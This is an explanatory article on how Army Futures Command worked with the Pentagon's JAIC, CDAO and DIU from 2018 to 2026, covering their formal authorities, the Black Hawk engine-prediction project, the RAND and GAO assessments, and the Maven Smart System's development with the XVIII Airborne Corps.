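# US Army Futures Command's relations with the Joint AI Center, the Chief Digital and AI Office and the Defense Innovation Unit

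## The organizations and their formal powers, 2018–2026

Army Futures Command ran the United States Army's modernization from 2018 until the Army dissolved it in October 2025. Its staff in Austin, Texas, worked out what equipment soldiers would need in future wars, oversaw much of the Army's research and tested prototypes in the field. The command also had a small AI office in Pittsburgh. In the same years, three organizations outside the Army worked on AI for the whole Department of Defense. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) opened in 2018, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) replaced it in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which dates from 2015, brings commercial technology into the armed services. Army and Pentagon staff often worked on the same problems, sometimes together and sometimes separately. A handful of memoranda, directives and statutes, several of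 which changed between 2018 and 2026, determined who could give orders to whom and whose money they spent.

### How the Pentagon divides the work

The armed services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit, train and equip forces, and the military departments that run them hold most of the defense budget. The combatant commands, such as Central Command in the Middle East, direct wars, using forces borrowed from the services. The Secretary of Defense is above them all and has a civilian headquarters called the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Its officials set policy, review the services' budgets and run several central offices. The JAIC, CDAO and DIU all belonged to this headquarters or answered to it. Since September 2025 the department has also used the name "Department of War". *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a Congressional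 Research Service paper, describes this name as a secondary designation under an executive order. The "Secretary of War" in recent documents is the Secretary of Defense.

A central office can pay for a prototype, but it does not own the helicopters or brigades that would use it, so a service has to take it over. Pentagon officials call this handover "transition". The prototype passes to an organization that will buy it in quantity, field it and maintain it. This is usually a program office, a team under a program manager who has money and a contracting staff. A new system is most secure as a program of record, which has its own approved line in the defense budget. Because the services draft their budgets roughly two years before the money arrives, a prototype that works well this year may have no line next year, and its backers must then find money elsewhere.

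### Army Futures Command

The Army issued the order establishing Futures Command in June 2018, and the command began work on 1 July. Its commander, at first John Murray, was a four-star general, like the heads of the Army's commands for training, supply and combat-ready forces. The headquarters started with twelve people. By 2019 the command had more than 17,000, mostly because the Army had moved existing laboratories and planning centers under it. The Army's budget for fiscal 2020 set aside $30 billion over five years for the command's six priorities: long-range fires, combat vehicles, helicopters, the communications network, air and missile defense, and the individual soldier's equipment.

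The command had a cross-functional team for each priority, plus one for navigation and one for simulated training. Each team brought together requirements writers, researchers and buyers. A requirement is the formal statement of what a new system must be able to do, and a major program cannot normally start without one. Murray also set up an Army Applications Laboratory to get new technology, including AI, to soldiers faster. The laboratory shared an office in Austin with DIU.

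Under Murray, Futures Command could define a need, fund research on it and build a prototype, but it depended on another part of the Army for production. The program managers who buy new weapons answer to a civilian, the Assistant Secretary of the Army for Acquisition, Logistics and Technology, as they did throughout the command's life.

### The JAIC's founding memorandum

Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan created the JAIC in a memorandum dated 27 June 2018 and placed it under the department's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy, who mainly oversaw networks and computing. Its first director was an Air Force lieutenant general, Jack Shanahan, no relation to the Deputy Secretary. He told a Senate subcommittee that his previous post was head of Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applied machine learning to drone video (Shanahan 2019).

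The law firm Covington & Burling summarized the memorandum for contractors in the National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update*. The JAIC was to run "National Mission Initiatives", large AI projects developed with several services to address urgent problems they shared. It was also to build a common stock of tools, shared data and reusable technology, work with industry, and help write standards for AI development. Deasy had 30 days to propose the first initiatives, the staff and a spending plan for fiscal 2018 and 2019. The Deputy Secretary noted that the center still needed funding for later years.

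Other parts of the department were "highly encouraged" to collaborate with the JAIC, and they had to coordinate any AI initiative that cost more than $15 million a year. Covington's lawyers say they had to coordinate with the JAIC, while ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, says they had to coordinate with the Chief Information Officer. The difference matters little, because the JAIC worked for that officer. The service or agency concerned kept authority over projects below the threshold, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018).

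Neither provision let the JAIC's director stop an Army project, claim a share of the Army's AI money or require the Army to adopt something the JAIC had built. Coordinating a project meant consulting about it, and a service could decline the encouragement without breaking a rule.

The center also lacked authority to sign its own contracts, so it bought through other agencies. In 2020 the General Services Administration, the government's civilian purchasing agency, awarded the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a contract on the center's behalf, worth up to $800 million, for AI in combat operations. General Shanahan said in the month of the award that the center would need its own buying authority within two years.

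### The Army's directive of 2 October 2018

The Army responded to the JAIC within months. Its chief information officer, Lt. Gen. Bruce Crawford, told a conference in Augusta, Georgia, that the Army might form an AI task force within 90 days. AFCEA's *Army Considering Artificial Intelligence Task Force* reports that he linked the idea to the new joint center, which he said the services supported. Inside Defense reported that Army Secretary Mark Esper signed the directive establishing the task force on 2 October 2018 and put it under Futures Command. The Army formally activated the task force on 1 February 2019 at Carnegie Mellon University's robotics center in Pittsburgh, according to NDIA's *Artificial intelligence’s birthplace hosts activation of Army task force*.

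In a briefing, the Army AI Task Force listed six charges:

- identify the machine-learning projects that the Army already had;
- develop methods for scaling projects up to the whole Army;
- review policies that stood in the way of fielding AI;
- establish an AI test bed;
- write a plan for finding and keeping skilled people;
- support the JAIC's National Mission Initiatives.

Helping the JAIC was one of the task force's six duties, and its office was very small. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems* reports that Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley, the first director, expected a staff of about 16 and had half of them at the time. None of the six duties gave the task force the power to buy. It could advise the cross-functional teams and write software for them. According to the same source, it also helped fit AI into existing programs of record, which other people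 managed.

Col. Douglas Matty, the deputy director, who became head of the CDAO in April 2025, gave the clearest account of what "support" meant. In the U.S. Army's *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, he confirmed that the charter required support for the JAIC. In an interview in The National Interest's *The Army Revealed to Us How It Plans to Win the Wars*, he described four main efforts that came from Esper's directive. He presented one of them, predictive maintenance (forecasting when parts will fail), as the partnership with the Department of Defense. In this case, support meant that the Army led part of a joint project and applied it to its own H-60 Black Hawk helicopter. The other three efforts, which served Army customers, were to pick out and rank targets for long-range fires, recognize threats automatically from combat vehicles, and manage the Army's personnel better.

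In an official notice, the U.S. Army (2020) later described the task force in broader terms, as leading all Army AI efforts and synchronizing them with the department's national initiatives. When the task force became a lasting organization, it took the name AI Integration Center, or AI2C.

### From the JAIC to CDAO and the Super Intelligence Office

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, Congress had the JAIC's director report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense rather than through the Chief Information Officer, and allowed the director to award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. The Pentagon's acquisition chief conferred the contracting authority in a memorandum that the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) dates to 31 August 2021. By December, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had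 decided to fold the JAIC into a larger office, and the JAIC held that authority as a separate body for nine months at most.

CDAO, the larger office, began work on 1 February 2022. On 1 June it fully absorbed the JAIC, along with the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers, and the office responsible for the department's main analytics platform. Hicks had its chief report directly to the Deputy Secretary. CDAO inherited the JAIC's buying authority, with all its limits, and gained a right of access to all of the department's data. Its chief could also request a waiver of a department regulation, and whoever was responsible for that regulation had to reply by a deadline. Toward the services, though, its role was again described as help. CDAO would create infrastructure to "support Components' development and deployment" of AI, and would "selectively scale" proven products.

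That direct line lasted until 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put CDAO under Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some former officials worried people would see the move as a demotion, and that a defense official replied it would add no layers of review. CDAO (2025) described the move as a way to speed up AI adoption.

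In January 2026, the Department of War's AI strategy (2026) gave each military department 30 days to name at least three AI projects to pursue alongside the Pentagon's own leading projects. CDAO tracks these projects and ranks them by speed and impact, and the Deputy Secretary and Michael receive monthly progress reports. The Army must now take part, whereas in 2018 it was only encouraged to. CDAO can rank the projects under this arrangement, but it can't fund or cancel them.

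CDAO most recently changed only its name, becoming the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Existing programs and partnerships continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). They include the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven. Pentagon leaders have directed the office to make it a program of record. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who now directs that program, Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

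### The Defense Innovation Unit

DIU is older than Futures Command and the JAIC. Secretary of Defense Ash Carter founded it in Silicon Valley in August 2015 as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, and in May 2016 he made it report directly to his office. From 2018 it reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In April 2023 it returned to the Secretary's direct supervision, with a new director, Doug Beck, who came from Apple.

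From early on, DIU had a quick way to buy, which the JAIC lacked. It uses "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most federal procurement rules. In 2016 its staff and contracting officers from the Army's contracting command in New Jersey worked out a procedure for awarding them. DIU publishes a problem, companies reply with short proposals, and the winners build prototypes. If a prototype succeeds, a military customer can order production from the same company without a new competition. That customer, usually one of the military services, still needs its own money for the order.

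DIU's place in the hierarchy shifted again on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Michael overall supervision of its administration, budgets and strategy. Hegseth's memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), also kept CDAO under Michael, but it left in place the relationship with the Secretary that a statute gives DIU's director. DIU therefore has two lines of authority, which may explain why later accounts sound as if nothing had changed. When Travis Metz became acting director in October 2026, an unnamed official told Vincent that Metz would report directly to Hegseth and that DIU sat "in the same place" as before (*Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (2026)).

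Hegseth wrote in the January memorandum that the services' "program offices own the last mile". DIU's role is to help those offices adopt what industry has already built. From the fiscal 2028 budget on, the officials who manage the services' acquisition portfolios must also set aside money to insert new technology rapidly, which would give transitions funding they have often lacked.

### The end of Futures Command

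The Army announced in May 2025 that it would merge Futures Command with its Training and Doctrine Command, which was responsible for schools and for the manuals on how to fight. On 2 October 2025, at a ceremony in Austin, the Army inactivated Futures Command and activated the merged command, called the Transformation and Training Command, which kept the Austin headquarters.

Much of the old command's modernization work went to a subordinate command, the Futures and Concepts Command at Fort Eustis, Virginia, which also received the Army's main research and development command and the cross-functional teams. The Army combined the teams with its existing requirements offices to form nine "future capability directorates", each for a field such as aviation, fires or intelligence.

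On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new four-star command for drones and autonomous warfare across all the services. The next day Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM (Scanlon (2026), *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). In mid-October the acting Army chief of staff, Gen. Christopher LaNeve, announced that the existing Futures and Concepts Command had become FASCOM (Sampson (2026), *LaNeve to industry*). It now also serves as the Army's component of the new joint command, according to Myers (2026), *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command*. Purchasing remains separate from FASCOM, as it was in 2018. Telle told the Army's acquisition chief to put a single office in charge of buying the most important autonomous systems.

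The Futures and Concepts Command at Fort Eustis took over the research and development command, the medical researchers and the analysts, but its January 2026 list of subordinate organizations did not include the AI Integration Center. The center may have stayed with the Austin headquarters that became the Transformation and Training Command, or it may be part of one of the larger units on the list.

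## Black Hawk engine prediction and the limits of the Joint AI Center's authority

Predictive maintenance for the H-60 helicopter is the clearest case of the JAIC and the Army building something together. The Army's main version is the UH-60 Black Hawk, and the other services fly their own versions, so a tool that worked for one service might carry over to the rest. That made the H-60 a sensible aircraft for a central office to start with. The potential savings were also large, since the Pentagon was spending $78 billion a year on maintenance, according to the JAIC's *Mission Ready*, a July 2020 account of its logistics work.

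### Who contributed what

The JAIC began the project in fiscal 2019, supplied money and management, and based its team in Pittsburgh, near Carnegie Mellon University and the Army AI Task Force. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, puts the JAIC's whole budget at $89 million that year and $242.5 million the next. JAIC and Army staff overlapped. Kyle Gaylor, who managed requirements for the JAIC's logistics program and ran the Carnegie Mellon project, was an Army chief warrant officer and a Black Hawk maintenance pilot.

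Carnegie Mellon's Auton Lab, a machine-learning group under Artur Dubrawski, built the engine model. The lab had already spent about ten years predicting faults in military aircraft, first the Air Force's F-16 and later the Osprey tilt-rotor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021). The JAIC was therefore paying for experience that other parts of the Pentagon had helped the lab gain.

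The 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment provided the data, the helicopters and the crews who would act on the results. Its pilots sometimes shut down their engines in the middle of a mission, and Dubrawski said they want to be certain the engines will start again. The 160th is an Army unit, but it flies for Special Operations Command, which, unlike most combatant commands, has its own money for equipment. This made the 160th, the JAIC's first customer, easier to serve than the Army's ordinary helicopter fleet would have been.

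Futures Command's exact contribution is less clear. In October 2019 the U.S. Army reported that data scientists at the AI Task Force, which then had seven people in its Pittsburgh office, were developing an application to alert flight crews when maintenance was due. All eight of the command's cross-functional teams had visited them to look for gaps that AI might fill, including the Future Vertical Lift team, which handled the command's helicopter priority. But neither the JAIC nor Carnegie Mellon mentions the helicopter team in describing the engine work, so its part was probably small or advisory.

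### From sensor readings to a warning

An H-60 has two T700 engines. A "hot start" happens when an engine overheats during startup, typically because too little air flows through it for the amount of fuel burning. A hot start can damage the turbine, and mechanics have to attend to the engine afterwards.

The engine health model estimates the probability of a hot start. Sensors on the aircraft record pressures, temperatures and engine speed, and researchers match these readings with maintenance records that show what later went wrong and when. A learning algorithm then searches for combinations of readings that tended to come before trouble, because each reading may look normal on its own. The finished model uses new readings from an engine to estimate its probability of a hot start, and the maintenance officer decides what to do.

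Dubrawski described the target slightly more broadly than the JAIC did. He said the project looked for early signs that an engine could fail within a few flight hours, such as overheating during start-up. The two descriptions are compatible, because a hot start is itself a fault and can also be a sign of a worse one.

The main technical difficulty was that nearly all the data came from healthy engines, because the 160th maintains its helicopters very well, and a learning algorithm also needs examples of failure. The lab's workarounds included models with the physics of the engine built in. These models encode how temperature, pressure and speed should change together, so they can flag departures from that pattern even when trained on few failures.

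Some simple arithmetic shows why rarity matters even after a model has learned something. These numbers are an illustration and not the project's own. Suppose that a hot start is coming in 10 of every 10,000 engine checks. A model catches 90 percent of those cases and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the healthy ones. It will give 9 correct warnings and about 500 false ones, so the chance that any given warning is right is

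0.001 × 0.9 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.018,

or less than 2 percent. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1 percent, the figure rises to about 47 percent. Meanwhile, a useless model that always reports "healthy" would be right 99.9 percent of the time, which is why overall accuracy is a poor measure here. Testing is difficult as well: with only ten real cases in the test data, one extra miss lowers the catch rate by ten points.

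The harm from false alarms depends on how the crew responds to a warning. Removing an engine from a helicopter is expensive, but sending a different helicopter on a mission may add little expense. The JAIC reported that the 160th was using the model to keep unhealthy engines off critical or remote missions and to plan maintenance.

### Poor records and the search for a new partner

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, called the Black Hawk tool the JAIC's first delivered product, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New AI Center Has Delivered Maintenance Tool For Black Hawks*. But on 7 May 2020 the JAIC published a request for information that described several basic problems as unsolved. Nextgov's *Pentagon Wants Better Data For Its Predictive Aircraft Maintenance AI* reports three of them: the historical aircraft data were not accurate or complete enough, it was difficult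 to make predictions from live data with models trained on old records, and mechanics in the field needed results they could trust.

The JAIC wanted a partner to help collect a full history for each H-60 in the Army, Navy and Air Force, train models on those histories, feed the models near-real-time data, and display the results to mechanics and planners. The 160th's model showed that a good lab with a willing customer could produce something useful for one regiment. Extending it across three services was a much larger job and required common data, which the JAIC did not have.

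Errors in the repair records were part of the trouble. After fixing a helicopter, a mechanic enters a code for the fault and describes the work in writing. Mechanics often enter the wrong code, and a model trained on the codes learns from those mistakes. The project's companion tool was for correcting the codes. Software of this sort can use the written description, which is often more reliable, to work out the correct code. In 2020 the JAIC also asked industry for tools to evaluate and score maintenance records.

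Other groups were working on the same weakness. The National Center for Manufacturing Sciences (NCMS), a research consortium, ran a project to find out whether H-60 sensor and maintenance data were good enough for AI analysis. NCMS's *CBM+ Data Characterization for AI-Based Predictive Maintenance Analysis* lists the JAIC, the services, the H-60 program offices and the Auton Lab as participants. NCMS's *Data Ontology Changes Maintenance Paradigm on a Global Scale* describes a second project, which spent a year on a common vocabulary for the Army's H-60 data. Without this kind of groundwork, a model trained on one service's records may not work on another's.

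The JAIC also paid for AutoFire, a tool for working out why an engine has failed. When a T700 engine fails in the field, mechanics may send it to the Army's depot in Corpus Christi, Texas, where technicians take it apart and write a report. A board of experts, which meets quarterly, then decides the root cause. An engine that lost torque, for example, might have sucked in a foreign object. AutoFire proposes the cause automatically. A Pentagon algorithmic-warfare office developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the customer was the Army's Aviation and Missile Command (Parrish, 2021, *AMCOM G-3 partners with JAIC*). That command looks after Army aircraft throughout their service lives, so it was a natural long-term owner for AutoFire.

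The JAIC listed the engine health model's "transition" from Carnegie Mellon to the 160th as a milestone, and crews were using it. But an aviation regiment does not normally retrain models, pay for years of software upkeep or supply the product to other units, as a program office would. The JAIC's and Carnegie Mellon's descriptions of the project also do not report how many hot starts the model caught, how many false alarms it raised or how many flying hours it saved. The evidence therefore supports little beyond the claim that the 160th adopted the model.

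### What the Army kept

The JAIC project ended in September 2020. Carnegie Mellon University reported in February 2021 that its Auton Lab was continuing to work on predictive maintenance as part of the Army AI Task Force, so the Army kept access to the researchers and what they had learned.

Four years later the task force's successor, AI2C, had an aviation maintenance application called Griffin Analytics. It predicts the maintenance, parts and supplies that helicopter units will need. *Commoditizing AI/ML Models* (Fairfield, Hyde and McCormick, 2024) lists its users as XVIII Airborne Corps, the Army Reserve's aviation command and Central Command. Soldiers wrote the software, and the Army owns the code.

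Some knowledge probably passed from the JAIC project to Griffin, but there is no good evidence that code or models did. Griffin tackles the same problem and comes from the same Army office. Two of the three officers who wrote the article, both data scientists at AI2C, also have master's degrees from Carnegie Mellon. But the article mentions neither the JAIC nor the Auton Lab's engine model, and it presents Griffin as the product of AI2C's own soldier-led development.

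Griffin's developers ran into a problem that the earlier project had left open. The Army had no consistent requirement for how good a prediction has to be. Fairfield and colleagues point out that a model that predicts 90 percent of part failures is almost worthless if it predicts them only one flight hour ahead, particularly when the spare part is not in stock. Researchers at West Point have been building a simulation that uses the share of failures a model catches, and how far ahead it catches them, to estimate the share of a unit's aircraft that would be ready to fly. The Army could then decide what readiness it wants and buy a model good enough to achieve it.

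### RAND's diagnosis

The H-60 project depended on willing partners. The 160th wanted reliable engines, Carnegie Mellon had the expertise, and the JAIC had money to spend, so nobody needed to give an order. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) examined how well the Pentagon was placed to spread AI more widely. They did the study at RAND, which does much of its research for the government, and held 102 interviews: 59 in the Department of Defense, nine in other federal agencies, 25 in industry and nine in universities.

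The RAND team's central finding was that the JAIC had far less power than its job required. It was supposed to synchronize AI work across the department, but it had no control over the services' spending and no clear means of enforcing the $15 million rule. It could keep a catalogue of AI projects, but the team doubted that this would do much to spread AI.

Many interviewees were also unsure what the JAIC was for and how it connected to the services. Some thought it should be a powerful agency, and others a center of expertise with little authority. The RAND team thought this confusion arose because the Pentagon itself had not decided what the JAIC should be, not because of bad publicity. Staffing probably made the problem worse, since the JAIC's first employees were mostly officers on six-month loan from the services, and at the time of the interviews the center expected to lose 70 percent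 of its personnel.

The services' own AI offices had little more authority than the JAIC. Tarraf and colleagues thought the Army AI Task Force looked like a cross between a small JAIC and one of Futures Command's cross-functional teams, with limited ability to direct AI projects elsewhere in the Army. Being inside Futures Command might also make it harder for the task force to work with the Army office responsible for business systems, which would handle much of the administrative AI. The Air Force's equivalent had a captain as one of its two leaders, and the powers of the Navy and Marine Corps task forces were unclear. So even if the JAIC and the Army task force agreed on a plan, neither could commit the Army to it.

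RAND offered two remedies. The first was to give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff. This would probably have needed an act of Congress, but Congress had just returned control over buying to the services in a 2018 reform. The second, which existing law allowed, was to strengthen a central AI office in each service and bring the offices' leaders together in a council under the JAIC's director. In either case, the director would appear at least once a year before the Deputy Secretary's senior management forum, where top officials settle disputes over resources.

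The first remedy calls for caution because the study, which recommended a stronger JAIC, was not independent of it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* points out that the JAIC's director chose RAND to do the study and that his office sponsored it. Congress had required a report but had not specified who should write it. The researchers also assumed that the JAIC would remain the focal point for military AI, so they did not seriously test the case for closing it or leaving the work to the services. Still, they criticized the JAIC for having no five-year plan and no precise objective, and their account of its legal powers does not depend on who paid them. Congress adopted neither remedy in full, and the powers it gave the JAIC for fiscal 2021 did not include control over service budgets.

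### The Joint Common Foundation

Interviewees across the Pentagon were keener on the JAIC's Joint Common Foundation than on its mission initiatives. The foundation was a shared cloud platform where any part of the department could find data, reuse algorithms, and build and test AI applications. It was meant to solve the H-60 team's kind of data problem for the whole department. It also suited an office with little authority, because people might use a good platform without being ordered to.

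The JAIC began work on the platform in 2019 and opened an unclassified version in March 2021. When GAO surveyed 39 organizations that year, 12 named the platform among their most important activities with the JAIC. But some services already had their own platforms, and the Pentagon had not decided who would be required to use the new one. The pandemic and the cancellation of a large cloud-computing contract delayed the full version. By November 2021 the JAIC still had not finished a plan for it.

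Officials told GAO in January 2023 that they had merged the platform's key parts into Advana, the department's main analytics system. CDAO confirmed in September 2025 that the department had stopped supporting the platform. CDAO reported that individual users and various programs had adopted its replacements.

### What the 2021 survey found

GAO's survey is the best available check on whether the H-60 project was typical. Between June and October 2021, GAO sent 61 questionnaires to the 39 organizations and got 54 back. Respondents listed the organizations they worked with on AI and rated how much they worked with each. GAO counted each listed link as a "connection", even if the other organization did not report it.

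| Type of organization (respondents) | Average connections per respondent | Little (%) | Some (%) | Moderate (%) | Great (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense intelligence agencies (4) | 20.8 | 9 | 28 | 28 | 35 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (1) | 19.0 | 0 | 34 | 8 | 58 |
| JAIC (5) | 18.8 | 24 | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense (9) | 14.4 | 4 | 62 | 18 | 16 |
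| Joint Chiefs of Staff (7) | 12.4 | 14 | 47 | 22 | 17 |
| Military services and National Guard (14) | 11.2 | 25 | 37 | 23 | 15 |
| Combatant commands (9) | 7.9 | 14 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Other defense agencies (5) | 5.8 | 31 | 14 | 45 | 10 |
| All (54) | 12.4 | 16 | 39 | 23 | 22 |

The last four columns show how respondents rated the extent of their collaboration. GAO labels these figures as numbers of connections, but they must be percentages, because every row adds up to 100 and the services alone reported 157 connections.

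Respondents from the services reported many connections, but they rated 62 percent of them as "little" or "some" collaboration and only 15 percent as "great", compared with 34 percent for the JAIC's respondents. A project like the H-60 one, with shared staff and a product in use, would presumably have been rated "great". The JAIC was not an especially weak partner, since others rated 49 percent of their 101 connections with it as "little" or "some", compared with 55 percent for all connections.

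These figures cannot show how well Futures Command itself worked with the Pentagon's central offices. GAO sent the Army six questionnaires, and the Army units it lists all belonged to Futures Command, including the AI Task Force, the cross-functional teams and several laboratories. But GAO did not publish the Army's results separately. It also counted DIU as part of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, so there is no separate figure for DIU.

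In written answers, respondents from 20 of the organizations said that unclear roles and responsibilities made collaboration harder. Almost all respondents (94 percent) used informal discussions with at least one partner, while written agreements covered only 23 percent of connections. One respondent complained that individual personalities got in the way, a predictable risk when cooperation depends on personal contacts.

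The last of GAO's seven recommendations was to issue guidance defining who does what in AI work across the services and the rest of the department. The Pentagon agreed with all seven and promised to act on this one once CDAO was fully running, which it expected by June 2022. CDAO got its charter in November 2024. A further directive on the roles of the services and other organizations had not appeared by August 2025, when the Pentagon ordered changes to the charter as part of CDAO's realignment. GAO has closed the other six recommendations as implemented and lists the one on roles as open.

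## Maven Smart System and CamoGPT: the Army and the Chief Digital and AI Office

The Maven Smart System spread much further than the JAIC's helicopter tool. An Army corps spent years making it usable for soldiers, while Pentagon offices outside the Army ran it and provided most of the funding. The chatbot CamoGPT, from AI2C (Futures Command's AI office), was the Army's own product from the start, and it soon had larger competitors.

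### From drone video to artillery

Project Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work created a small team under the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and put Col. Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and data from other sensors sat in separate systems. Cukor later estimated that staff had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main company on the project.

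The Army first gave Cukor a military intelligence brigade to work with, but he wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations and found a keener partner in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a North Carolina headquarters that sends troops abroad at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study, credits two of the corps's officers in particular: Col. Joe O'Callaghan, an artilleryman, and the commander, Gen. Michael Kurilla. Because Kurilla judged the developers by how efficiently the corps could find and hit targets, they were free to change the software as they went. The turn toward artillery caused friction because it used money and technology that the intelligence community had expected to use for its own analysis.

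In 2022 the Pentagon divided the project. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, took over the computer-vision models. CDAO paid for licenses to the Maven Smart System and managed its text-based functions. According to a Palantir statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), NGA's part became a program of record in 2023. That program, also called Maven, is separate from the Maven Smart System, the software commanders and their staffs use to see and act on the models' detections.

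### How a detection becomes a strike

The Maven Smart System shows data from satellites, drones and radar on a single map, along with the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. Computer-vision models search the images for vehicles and other objects and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then checks the models' labels.

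If the analyst accepts the detection, a few clicks move it into the targeting process. Staff remove anything that is not a lawful, valid target and rank the rest by priority. The software proposes weapons that could strike each target and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The strike request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, analysts examine new images to judge the damage.

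Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Ending those transfers accounts for much of the time saved. The commander's approval is still a separate step, but its value depends on whether people have time to question what the software shows.

### Scarlet Dragon

The XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters in 2020. The corps later held three a year. Each series started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

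Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. O'Callaghan set goals for each cycle, companies wrote software to meet them, and soldiers tried the results in the next exercise. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies in and dropped them as needed. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and sometimes two competed on the same task. Engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what annoyed them. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers told the developers, who improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

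Other services and combatant commands connected their own equipment in October 2021, and NATO members joined an exercise in 2023. In a late 2025 exercise, an artillery brigade received targeting data through Maven while loading a rocket launcher onto an Air Force transport plane.

The best-known result compares staff sizes. Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. If the two figures measured the same thing, that would be a hundredfold reduction in staff.

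The figures are good evidence that a small team could run the process with Maven, but weak evidence of how much labor it saves in combat. Probasco does not explain how performance was measured or who counted toward each total. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who moved and hid, while the corps was in an exercise. The figure of 20 for the corps may also leave out people whose work the corps relied on, such as the companies' engineers and NGA's model builders. Probasco's team attended one development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed people involved in the project, who had reasons to think well of it. CSIS repeated the comparison in 2026 but added no measurements.

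Claims about speed have similar gaps. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain, but CSIS's summary gives no baseline time for either figure. Army leaders also hope that a unit will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to strike or dismiss a target, but the corps has not reported achieving this. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

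### What Futures Command contributed

The XVIII Airborne Corps came under Forces Command, which prepared the Army's combat units, so Scarlet Dragon was not a Futures Command program.

Futures Command's clearest contribution was contracting. The Army Research Laboratory, which was part of the command's research organization, managed Maven's main contracts. According to Probasco, 70 percent of the funding went through the laboratory's open call for research proposals. Work had given Cukor's team its own budget, and the laboratory provided a flexible legal route for spending it, which let O'Callaghan set goals every 90 days without first writing a formal requirement. In September 2024 the laboratory also gave Palantir a five-year contract, worth about $100 million, to widen access to the system, GovConWire reported.

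One of the exercise observers Probasco quotes, Maj. Adam Schinder, came from the Joint Modernization Command, which ran field experiments for Futures Command. He praised the frequent exercises because they let the corps tackle small problems one at a time.

Probasco's list of the project's supporters includes the Army Research Laboratory, NGA and DIU, but not AI2C. The corps did use AI2C's Griffin software, but for helicopter maintenance. However, the Army AI Task Force's earlier targeting project for long-range fires was similar to Maven's work for the corps.

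Maven also overlapped with Project Convergence, a series of large experiments that Futures Command began in the Arizona desert in 2020 to connect the Army's sensors and weapons. The command later brought in the other services and allies. The first experiment used Army software called FIRESTORM to recommend which weapon should fire at a target, and the Maven Smart System makes the same kind of recommendation. But Project Convergence tested whether many systems could work together, while the corps kept improving one system for daily use.

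Project Linchpin, a third Army effort, belonged to the Army's separate acquisition branch. It was meant to give Army programs a common way to train, test and update AI models, starting with those for sensors. Army officials argued that each program office would otherwise have to build its own process and might come to depend on a single supplier. This is a reasonable case for an Army program, because Maven was built around a headquarters and its staff, while Linchpin's models were meant to run inside Army equipment. But both efforts needed models that recognize military objects, and it is unclear how much of Maven's data or code Linchpin reused.

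### Who runs, pays for and buys Maven in 2026

CDAO moved the Maven Smart System from prototype to production in May 2024 with a five-year Palantir contract worth up to $480 million. The first order, for $153 million, paid for more software licenses, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would give access to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

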